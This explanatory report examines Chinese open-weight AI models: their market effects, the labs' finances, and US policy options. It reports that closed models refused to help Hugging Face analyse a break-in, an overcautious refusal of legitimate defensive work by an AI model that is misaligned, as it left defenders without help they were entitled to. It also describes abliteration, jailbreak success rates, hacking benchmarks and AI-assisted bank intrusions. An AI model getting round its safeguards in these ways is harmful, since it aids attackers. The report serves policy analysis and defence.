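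Investment has risen so far. About two weeks after Kimi K3 came out, Amazon raised its planned 2026 capital spending from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Alphabet raised its range from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, according to The Business Times' *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index likely to retreat after recent rally*. In November Anthropic raised $81.34 billion by selling shares to the public, more than any company before it.

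Money has become harder to raise since then. On 25 November Anthropic's shares traded 11 percent below their offering price, and the yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reached almost 18 percent, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Investors blamed the industry's debts, the prospect of more regulation after the midterm elections, new tariffs and inflation. Cheap models could make the debts harder to repay by reducing borrowers' income. Five large American technology companies raised $163 billion in net debt in the first half of 2026, up from $90 billion in all of 2025, according to a report by the research firm Rhodium Group, summarised in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

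There is no sign yet that American compute has fallen or that the American lead has shrunk. Nvidia's sales doubled in a year to $115.8 billion last quarter, and the company expects $130 billion this quarter, though buyers order chips months ahead and not all are American. Rhodium estimates this year's spending at about $139 billion on AI infrastructure in China and about $800 billion on data centres in the United States. American laboratories also pulled further ahead on the main public tests between July and November. So the evidence clearly supports the first link in the chain and perhaps the second. If the remaining links follow, they will probably take years, because investors committed the money for this year's chips earlier.

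### The chipmakers' argument

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, argues the opposite. He says cheap models let more people and businesses use AI, which increases total token use and therefore demand for chips. "Free AI should be great for chips," he said in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*. He thinks many users will still pay closed laboratories for convenience, reliability and better performance. Huang has an interest in this view because Nvidia sells chips to people who run open or closed models.

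Whether the argument works depends on why the price fell. The number of chips the world needs is the number of tokens people use divided by the number each chip produces. If the price fell only because sellers accepted thinner margins, each token takes as much computation as before, and any extra use raises demand for chips. But if a new design gets four times as many tokens out of each chip, demand for chips falls unless people use at least four times as many tokens.

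Companies that sell models need demand to rise more than Nvidia does. After an 80 percent price cut, OpenAI has to sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn the same revenue. So Huang could be right about Nvidia even if cheap models hurt OpenAI badly. MacroMicro, which sells research to investors, similarly separates the threat to laboratories' prices from the threat to total demand for compute.

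### The markets after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion, or about 17 percent, in a single day after DeepSeek released R1. The record loss reflected a fear that laboratories would need fewer chips. Demand for Nvidia's chips kept growing, and its quarterly revenue has since roughly tripled. This is good evidence that the fear was wrong about the next two years, but weaker evidence that cheap models caused the growth, because American laboratories were also buying chips for larger training runs and for their own closed models.

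The Kimi K3 scare was more about who would pay for chips. Mint's *China's moonshot AI adds to chip investors' worries* explained that cheap models threaten Anthropic and OpenAI, whose demand for compute supports much of the industry's capital spending. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell as much as 5.7 percent and chip shares in Asia fell more than 6 percent, according to NDTV Profit's *Chips Stocks Sink Into Bear Market As 105% AI Rally Fizzles*.

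The index closed down only 1.6 percent on Friday. It had lost about 10 percent over the week, so most of the fall came earlier. The index had more than doubled between March and June, and CNA's *Chip stock pullback sparks worries about AI rally strength, leveraged trades* also mentions profit-taking, investors who had borrowed to buy shares, and a report that Google's next model was months late.

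Nvidia closed down 2.21 percent that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026). Gordon writes that the company lost almost $600 billion after K3, but a 2.21 percent fall would be nearer $100 billion. The larger figure may cover several days or be a mix-up with the DeepSeek episode. Z.ai's shares fell 40 percent in the two days after K3's launch, presumably because K3 competes directly with GLM.

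The chip index reached its low on 29 July, two days after Moonshot published K3's weights, and then rose more than 14 percent in two weeks as Amazon and Alphabet announced higher spending. Investors who sold because of K3 had expected spending to fall instead, at least in the near term.

Chip shares fell much further in the autumn. Nvidia lost 47.5 percent between 6 October and 20 November, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). On 5 November, one of the worst days, it lost almost $450 billion in value. Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights the day before, but IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026) attributes the fall to interest rates, debt, possible limits on data centres and a poor forecast from Qualcomm. Part of the later decline followed the news that Huang was leaving.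 Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, and its shares jumped by as much as 35 percent.

The latest fall in chip stocks is closer to what investors feared, which was that open-weight models would take revenue from American labs and leave them unable to pay for compute. The chip index lost 6.4 percent on 4 December, a day after passing 10,000, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*. The immediate cause was news that OpenAI's revenue was flat, which made investors doubt that it could pay for all the compute it has ordered. Evidence that customers are leaving OpenAI for open-weight models would make the fear behind July's sell-off look much better founded. Two days before the fall, though, the index was still 35.9 percent above its end-2025 level, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026).

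### Who gains and loses in the United States

Companies that build products on AI models gain most clearly from free weights, because models are one of their largest costs. About 200 smaller technology companies told the administration in July that restricting open-weight models would weaken American startups, according to The Week's *China's 'open-weight' models might be the future*.

Hosts such as Groq and Fireworks gain customers, since most users would rather pay someone than run their own servers. But twenty-six companies selling the same GLM model can't all earn much from it, and those that do well will mostly have cheaper hardware or software that gets more tokens out of it. The big cloud companies are in a stronger position because they rent out the machines and already have the customers. Amazon added GLM-5.3 to its Bedrock service in October and will share the revenue with Z.ai,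 张 reports.

Chipmakers gain if total AI use grows fast enough, as Huang expects. In the short run, though, they could lose sales if cheap models hurt the laboratories that buy their chips. CoreWeave and similar firms face more risk because they borrowed to buy chips and need customers to keep renting them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have the most to lose. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, through its own interface or a cloud marketplace, and these customers can compare prices task by task. OpenAI also has a large consumer business, and people who like ChatGPT are less likely to switch because of token prices. But only about 5 percent of its 900 million weekly users paid in 2025.

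OpenAI and Anthropic can still earn a great deal from the hardest tasks. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, one investor predicts that open models will eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries and leave 5 percent for OpenAI or Anthropic. Even then, the 5 percent could be worth more than the rest, since customers pay a hundred times as much for Fable as for a small model. But both companies' investment plans assume much more than that. On 20 November the stock market valued Anthropic at about $1.16 trillion, roughly 17 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

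It is harder to say whether free weights help or hurt Google, Meta and Microsoft. Google sells closed models and also hosts open ones. Meta released a closed frontier model in October and published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model three days later. Meta earns its money from advertising, so cheap models cost it little revenue and hurt its rivals.

### Whether the Chinese laboratories can afford it

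Revenue at the Chinese laboratories is small but growing fast. Z.ai's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. In 2025 it had lost 4.7 billion yuan ($680 million) on revenue of 724 million yuan, according to Fortune (2026).

Chinese developers' margins are thin. Rhodium estimates that DeepSeek kept about 45 percent of its revenue in July after the direct cost of providing its services, against about 65 percent for Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai kept about 26 percent and MiniMax 18 percent. Z.ai has also moved away from its more profitable business, installing private systems for governments and banks, because that work is hard to expand. Its share of Z.ai's revenue fell from 73.7 percent in 2025 to 13.5 percent in the first half of 2026.

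For now investors cover the difference. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, up from about 9 billion yuan in all of 2025. If each of the four lost three times as much a year as Z.ai did in 2025, that money would last about three years. Losses may grow faster than this, but the companies are not about to run out of money.

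Investors have paid high prices, so they could change their minds. In September, DeepSeek was valued at 163 times its annual revenue and Moonshot at about 50 times, compared with 34 times for OpenAI, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). The state provides some protection. Rhodium attributes about a quarter of this year's direct investment in Chinese AI to state-owned funds and related institutions. But ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued in April that Beijing was unlikely to spend the billions needed to subsidise open models, and that it cares more about hardware.

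Alibaba and ByteDance can afford to publish for longer because they make money elsewhere. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services grew 45 percent in the second quarter, to $7.1 billion. But Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are spending heavily, and their combined free cash flow fell to negative 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, from positive 170 billion a year earlier.

A laboratory short of money would probably copy Alibaba, publishing small models and charging for its flagship, either by withholding the weights or by taking a share of what hosts earn. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects more of these charges. They may be hard to collect, because American copyright law usually requires a human author, so a court might not treat weights as protected, and because a laboratory can't easily find out who is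 running its model or how much they earn from it. Amazon and Microsoft are likely to sign agreements anyway, because they want early access to the next model and have reputations to protect. Small hosts, which often have the lowest prices, have less reason to sign.

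## What governments can still control once weights are public

A laboratory that can't find out who is running its model can't stop them from misusing it. A government can't solve this by ordering the laboratory to act, because the laboratory no longer controls the copies. The government's other options depend largely on who would have had the same abilities without the model.

### What a developer gives up on release

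Every request to a closed model passes through its maker's servers, so the maker can watch for dangerous requests, ban the people who send them, fix a weakness for all customers at once, or withdraw the model. When Anthropic found this year that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", it banned and reported the accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

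Publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's control over how people use it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute. Before release, the developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, leave dangerous material out of the training data and write conditions into the licence. But criminals ignore licences, and anyone who has the weights can undo refusal training. The developer can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to switch to it.

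Governments also lose the power to shut a model down once its weights are public. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. Fable 5 was on sale again by July, but the episode shows that a government can shut down a closed model with one letter. It couldn't do this to Kimi K3, because other people have copies of it.

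### How easily users remove the safeguards

Users can edit a model's weights to stop it refusing requests, a technique known as abliteration. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated". Many are probably versions of the same few models. The House Homeland Security Committee says that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in compute.

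*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers made a version of GLM-5.3 with weaker refusals that could still do most of the model's normal tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers also used simple tricks to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

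Anthropic sells closed models and was comparing its own with a competitor's, so this is not a neutral test. But other testers found similar weaknesses. DeepSeek's V4-Pro only occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking exercises, and the testers got past those refusals by trying a few more times. Mindgard, which sells AI security, took a week to get Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to produce dangerous information about weapons and attacks. It says Moonshot has not replied to its warning.

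There is less evidence about real attacks than about tests. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports cited by the House committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. It is hard to say how much the model contributed, since skilled hackers were breaking into banks long before AI. Closed models don't prevent such attacks either. The Chinese-speaking hacker who targeted as many as 100 organisations used an older version of Claude alongside DeepSeek and Kimi. Anthropic can close an account when it discovers such use, but nobody can cut off a hacker who runs the weights privately.

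### How far open models trail in hacking

The harm a model without safeguards can do is limited by its abilities. AISI tested several models on 70 short hacking exercises, from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

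AISI used these results to estimate that open models trail by four to seven months. AISI treats the network simulation as weaker evidence because it has only a few such tests. The simulated networks also have no defenders, so they are a poor test of how the models would do against a well-protected company.

The open models were also cheaper to use. At the makers' list prices, one attempt at the long exercise cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far as the others.

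In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen, and AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would match them. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came close on at least one test, ExploitBench, where it built complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's tests as Kumari reports them. Open models had been improving quickly on this benchmark, and weeks earlier CAISI had measured Kimi K3 at 32 percent, well above GLM-5.2. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, which puts it four to five months behind Mythos Preview.

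AISI describes this gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good models. Selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it, and Fasano and colleagues don't say how many of the 10,000 had reached that stage.

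### Why defenders want models they can run

Defenders need strong models too, and closed ones are sometimes no use to them. In July, closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the break-in, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Because the company ran the model itself, it also kept the evidence in-house, including more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. Hugging Face concluded that closed models should keep their safeguards but that defenders should have a vetted model of their own in reserve.

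This case is good evidence that some defenders need a model under their own control, but not that everyone does. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, suggests that a closed laboratory could give vetted emergency teams a private copy, or relax its safeguards for them while they deal with an attack. But vetting reaches only the defenders someone thinks to vet. Much of the world's software depends on volunteers, and many hospitals and small companies have no security team that a laboratory would recognise. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their own systems.

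### A model of who withholding delays

Commey's paper formalises this trade-off. In it, a laboratory has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can keep the model closed, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with almost none.

If a laboratory withholds a model, well-resourced attackers, such as spy agencies and organised criminals, might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a competitor's release. Defenders can look for a substitute too, but often have fewer ways to get one. Casual attackers mostly have no alternative.

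The model assumes that each group *i* finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, *λ*, per year. The average wait is then 1/*λ* years, and the chance that the group still has nothing after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). Publishing the weights gives every group the model at once. Compared with withholding, it therefore adds this much to a group's expected capability after *t* years:

*qᵢ · e^(−λᵢt)*

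Here *q* is how useful the model is to that group. A group gains more from release the longer it would otherwise have had to wait.

To compare the gains, let *φ* be the harm an attacking group does with one unit of capability, or the harm that defenders prevent with it. Let *I* be the lasting loss that comes from being unable to recall the model. With S for well-resourced attackers, O for casual ones and D for defenders, withholding reduces harm over the period if:

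*φ_S q_S e^(−λ_S t) + φ_O q_O e^(−λ_O t) + I > φ_D q_D e^(−λ_D t)*

The effect of releasing a model's weights depends on how the harm it adds compares with the harm it helps defenders prevent. If well-resourced attackers find substitutes for the model faster than defenders do, and the model is equally useful to both, release helps defenders more. Release can still do more harm than good because it gives casual attackers something they could not otherwise get.

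The example below shows how much depends on the waiting times. It covers one year and uses the average waits in Commey's baseline, about 13 months for well-resourced attackers and 17 for defenders. Its weights are invented, and *I* is zero.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Capability that release adds after a year | Weight | Effect of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 13 months | 0.39 | 100 | 39 units of harm |
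| Casual attackers | never | 1.00 | 30 | 30 units of harm |
| Defenders | 17 months | 0.50 | 100 | 50 units of harm prevented |

Release adds 69 units of harm and prevents 50, so withholding is better by 19.

Now suppose a rival laboratory has a close substitute that well-resourced attackers can get in three months on average. Release gives them almost nothing they would not have had after a year, so the harm it adds through them falls from 39 units to 2. In total, release now adds 32 units of harm and prevents 50. Withholding therefore leaves people worse off by 18 units, because it mainly keeps the model from defenders. A lasting loss of 20 units would reverse the result again.

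The Chinese laboratories, unlike this rival, publish their substitutes to everyone. If casual attackers and defenders also get the substitute after about three months, all the effects in the table shrink to 2 units or less, and after a year it makes little difference whether the first laboratory withheld its model. In that case, withholding delays access by about three months, and its value depends on what defenders do in that time.

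Commey also calculates the chance that selected defenders have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the planned public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate *μ* and the head start lasts *τ* years, the chance is:

*μ / (μ + λ_S) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))*

In the baseline, defenders take about five months on average to deploy protection. A five-month head start succeeds 55 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a two-week one. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By this estimate, that is far too short for most defenders to prepare. But if attackers find a substitute in three months on average, even an unlimited head start succeeds only 38 percent of the time.

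In a fuller version that also counts benefits such as privacy and competition, Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 percent, permanent withholding in 18.3 percent and publishing with minimal safeguards in 6.8 percent. These percentages depend on which assumptions Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities. Permanent withholding was best in 7.7 percent of cases when the range of assumptions was narrow and 32.3 percent when it was wide.

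The model also treats each group's wait as independent of the others', so it can't account for a single event, such as a Chinese release, that supplies everyone on the same day. It counts a substitute as either adequate or useless, though a real one may be good at finding flaws and bad at carrying out an attack. Most importantly, nobody has measured the waiting times, or how many casual attackers would act if they could. AISI's gap of four to seven months compares release dates, not how long a particular attacker has to wait.

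Laboratories are poor judges of these questions because each benefits from the answer it gives. As Commey points out, a closed laboratory earns subscription income by withholding its weights, whether or not that makes anyone safer. A laboratory that publishes its weights gains users and weakens its competitors, while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

### Washington's policy since 2025

The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but excluded published weights, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. It formally removed the control on model weights when it tightened chip controls in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

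The July 2025 AI Action Plan favoured open release. It said that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and that "they also have geostrategic value". It supported wider access to compute for those who build them. The main worry at the time was that America published too little.

Safety became more urgent in 2026, after Anthropic's warnings about Mythos. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to define "covered frontier models" and set up a voluntary programme for testing them. Participating companies give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

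Within days of Kimi K3's announcement in July, there were reports that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Four days after those reports, on 24 July, a group of companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir published a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter did not mention China and that none of its first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

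Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models would concentrate the risk of failure. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to invest in compute, datasets and evaluation tools. It also defends distillation as a normal technique, but accepts that unlawful copying from closed models raises legitimate concerns.

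Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counts 235 signatories by 2 August and credits Microsoft with organising the letter, while Rogin and Frankel credit Nvidia.

Most signatories stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run them, while Amazon, Microsoft and Fireworks host them. DoorDash and Coinbase save money by using them. OpenAI publishes some weights and may also have wanted to avoid rules that could later cover its own models. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells only closed models, so it would gain from restrictions on cheaper open ones.

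On 4 August White House officials told the leading American laboratories that the testing programme would not cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities were to go to the government before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) relayed American reports that open models might be reviewed later if they made a breakthrough. A month later the government still had not published the testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

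The exemption made some sense as a way to promote open models, and a voluntary programme could hardly have made Moonshot take part. But it is odd as a safety measure, because the government can correct a closed model's faults after release but not an open one's. GLM-5.3 came out weeks later with hacking abilities close to those of Mythos Preview, roughly the kind of breakthrough that was supposed to bring open models under review.

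Congress has done more to promote American models than to restrict Chinese ones. A bill that advanced in early September would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 November the House committees published their report, with 12 recommendations.

The administration is also considering making American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, says the aim is to discourage use without imposing restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed the idea, but it is unclear whether it will become a formal rule.

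This Congress is spending most of its remaining time on chips, since the annual defence bill may tighten controls on them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a broad AI safety bill, to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. None of the changes it describes is specific to open weights. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January will lapse, and Democrats will then control both chambers.

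The change of party could matter for open weights. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, told Rogin and Frankel that "it would be wrong to just ban the models" and that a federal agency should instead test them all for safety, privacy and security. The Republican chairmen who wrote the November report will lose their posts. A testing law therefore seems more likely next year than a general ban, though President Trump could veto either.

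### Banning American companies from using Chinese models

A ban could cover federal agencies, critical industries or every company in the country. The House report recommends something narrower than a ban on every company. It would prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop companies from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Federal civilian agencies already exclude DeepSeek, but Reuters reported in September that a government website for searching proposed regulations was running on a model from Alibaba, another Chinese company.

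Testing probably can't find a hidden trigger in a model, so it is reasonable to ban a rival state's models from the systems where sabotage would do the most damage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Rogin and Frankel that the trouble with these models is "that they're Chinese," not that they are open-source. He believes Washington has confused the two questions.

Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the House report's account of the risks "a bit handwavy", because any AI system might have faults that tests miss. He thinks companies should take precautions wherever a model comes from, and cites DoorDash, which treats everything its Chinese models write or propose as untrusted. This is good advice for a food delivery company but less reassuring for a power grid, where one bad action that gets past the checks could do serious harm.

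A general ban would work against American hosts, which need to advertise what they sell, and against large companies with lawyers. It would be much harder to enforce against a derivative with a new name. For example, Cursor's Composer 2 is built on a Moonshot model, and lawmakers would have to decide whether Cursor's customers are using a Chinese model. A disclosure rule would have the same problem, because a company can't disclose a model it doesn't know is inside a product it bought.

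Neither kind of ban would reduce misuse, because hackers and foreign governments don't follow American procurement rules. A ban would also take cheap models away from American defenders. Some officials oppose a ban mainly for commercial reasons. They told Rogin and Frankel that a crackdown would make American developers less competitive and give Beijing the rest of the world's market.

### Blacklists and sanctions

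The Entity List restricts what American suppliers can send to a listed company, which can make chips harder to get, but it doesn't stop Americans from downloading the company's models or hosts from selling access to them. Z.ai is already on the list, according to the House committee, yet it published GLM-5.3 in August and Amazon began selling access to the model in October.

Scott Bessent has threatened Treasury sanctions over distillation. These would go further, since they generally bar Americans from doing any business with the sanctioned company. They would probably end arrangements such as Amazon's revenue sharing with Z.ai and deter some foreign investors and banks. They might also lead Hugging Face to remove the company's page.

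If the United States sanctioned a Chinese laboratory, copies of its models that people had already downloaded would keep working. American sanctions law exempts informational materials, and it is unclear whether model weights would count. Sanctions could also push a laboratory to publish more, because it would lose foreign customers who pay for access and so have less income to protect. However, the threat of sanctions would give a laboratory that hopes to sell in America a strong reason not to distil American models.

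So far these have only been threats. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), no designation for distillation had followed by mid-October, and Reuters reported in November that officials had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies. American laboratories have relied on technical defences instead. These may work better because they make copying harder while it is happening, whereas sanctions require proof and come after the model is public.

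### Testing every capable model

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that they should still have to meet safety requirements. All developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. For American laboratories, this could work much as it does for closed models, provided the tests happen before the weights are published. The tests should also cover versions with the safeguards deliberately removed, since users will remove them within days.

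CAISI can test a Chinese model only after its weights are released. The results can show defenders what to expect, but they can't undo the release. Testing before release would need the laboratory's consent, and a rule covering all Chinese laboratories would need Beijing's consent.

Washington could require a model to be tested before it is sold in the United States. The rule would apply to hosts, the companies that run the model for customers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that such companies are often in the best position to deal with misuse. A host can watch for dangerous requests and close accounts, just as the maker of a closed model can. The largest models are hard to run without a host. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together for Kimi K3. Most people therefore use these models through a company that a government can find.

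This approach would miss smaller models, hosts in other countries and anyone with access to a large cluster, including every major intelligence service. Its coverage will shrink as developers compress strong models to run on cheaper machines. But it could prevent much of the casual misuse, which is the kind that releasing weights increases most in Commey's model. It is also one of the few measures that would apply equally to Chinese and American weights.

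### Supporting American open models

If American companies use Chinese models because they are cheap and adaptable, better American models would reduce that dependence without a ban. Uren considers this the House report's best idea. American companies already offer open-weight models, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam, but the House committees found none that competes with the Chinese models on both price and performance. An article in Just Security argues that closing down American open models would not slow China and would send the rest of the world to Chinese ones.

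Government support for American open-weight models can reduce dependence on Chinese ones, and with it the influence Beijing might gain by withholding a new version. It does not reduce misuse. If American laboratories publish models as strong as GLM-5.3, attackers will have more to choose from, although the additional harm is small if the Chinese models are already available.

Money and computing time may not be enough to produce strong open models, because the laboratories best able to make them earn their income from closed ones. The leading laboratories are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against security threats and distillation without risking a breach of antitrust law. The Manhattan Institute has proposed granting this protection only to laboratories that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed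 an independent risk evaluation.

The schedule matters because developers can't plan around irregular American releases. The institute also expects hosts to compete on price, as they do with Chinese models. Laboratories could keep their newest models closed, giving up only some of their advantage in exchange for better protection against copying.

The proposal's requirements are hard to meet together, as the institute admits. The models must be good enough to replace Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and not so revealing that they help competitors copy closed models. GLM-5.3 makes this harder. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release in April, so an American open model with similar hacking skills would probably fail a strict evaluation. A weaker one might pass but lose customers to Z.ai. Developers could remove the hacking skills and keep the rest, as Moonshot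 and Tencent tried to do this autumn. Most companies want a model for customer service or ordinary programming and would lose little. However, Moonshot's published version kept most of its hacking ability, so the method is far from complete.

The laboratories might also refuse, because Anthropic and OpenAI would be creating cheap competitors to their own products and can already defend themselves against distillation individually. Congress could make the exchange more attractive by also offering compute, or less voluntary by tying it to federal contracts. Antitrust protection carries a risk too, since companies that may legally discuss threats could also find it easier to coordinate on prices or on which customers to refuse.

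## Competitor, adversary or enemy: what industry leaders say

American executives disagree about China most sharply over whether to sell it chips, the main thing Washington can still withhold once a model's weights are public. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, both oppose a ban on Chinese models, want the United States to stay ahead and favour some contact with China. Both have also called China an adversary. But Huang wants to sell it some of Nvidia's advanced chips, while Amodei wants to stop such sales altogether.

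### What each word commits a speaker to

Suppose a sale of American chips would earn $1 billion and make Chinese AI somewhat better. Someone who sees China as a competitor would approve the sale, provided that American companies stay ahead. Someone who sees China as an adversary would first ask what the Chinese army or security services could do with the chips, and might allow an older type but refuse the newest. Someone who sees China as an enemy would consider any improvement in Chinese AI bad in itself, even if it only produced better translation apps, and would approve the sale only if America gained more than China did.

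Each word also implies a different policy on Chinese models. If China is a competitor, an American company should use whichever model is the best value. If China is an adversary, the company can let a Chinese model answer customers' emails, but a power grid shouldn't depend on one. If China is an enemy, even using the model for emails is a problem, because every company that uses a Chinese model strengthens the laboratory that made it.

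Competitors' researchers ordinarily talk to each other, though each side keeps its trade secrets. Adversaries can still discuss dangers they share, such as biological weapons made with AI, and sign narrow treaties that each side can verify. Enemies have little reason to do either, because each side loses from anything that makes the other safer or stronger.

"Foreign adversary" is also a legal category in some US rules, and it includes China. Other rules, such as the November one on remote computing, apply to China because it is under a US arms embargo. Suppliers have to follow these rules whatever their chief executives call China.

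Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, treated the choice of word as unimportant when he opened a hearing on chip exports on 3 December 2026. "Competitor, adversary, or whatever term you prefer, there will be a winner," he said (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He added that losing was not an option. But the idea that only one country can win fits an enemy better than a competitor, because it means every Chinese gain brings an American defeat closer. Competitors can both do well, as Boeing and Airbus have for decades.

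### Huang's case for selling chips

In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned Huang about China for nearly forty minutes. In *Jensen Huang*, Patel said he was undecided about chip sales and was deliberately arguing against his guest's position, as he had done with Amodei.

Patel asked Huang to imagine that Chinese laboratories had enough chips to train a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find flaws in widely used software, and to run millions of copies of it. Huang replied that China already had enough to train one, and that Anthropic had used a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power. He said China makes at least 60 percent of the world's mainstream chips, has half of the world's AI researchers, and has so much electricity that it can make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

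If that is right, withholding chips can't prevent the danger. Huang thinks the safest course is to talk. "Victimizing them, turning them into an enemy, likely isn't the best answer," he said, then added, "They are an adversary." He wants American and Chinese researchers to agree on what nobody should use AI for. A moment later he blamed the lack of such talks on America's "current attitude about China as an adversary", so he doesn't use the word very consistently.

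Huang argues for selling chips to China because developers write software for the chips they have. He says half of the world's AI developers are in China, and that if they can't buy from Nvidia, they will write for Huawei. Chinese open models will then run best on Huawei's chips, and users in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia will buy the chips that run those models without extra work. He compares this to telecommunications, where he thinks American policy drove American companies out of most of the world's markets. He would still give American customers the newest chips first and in the largest numbers.

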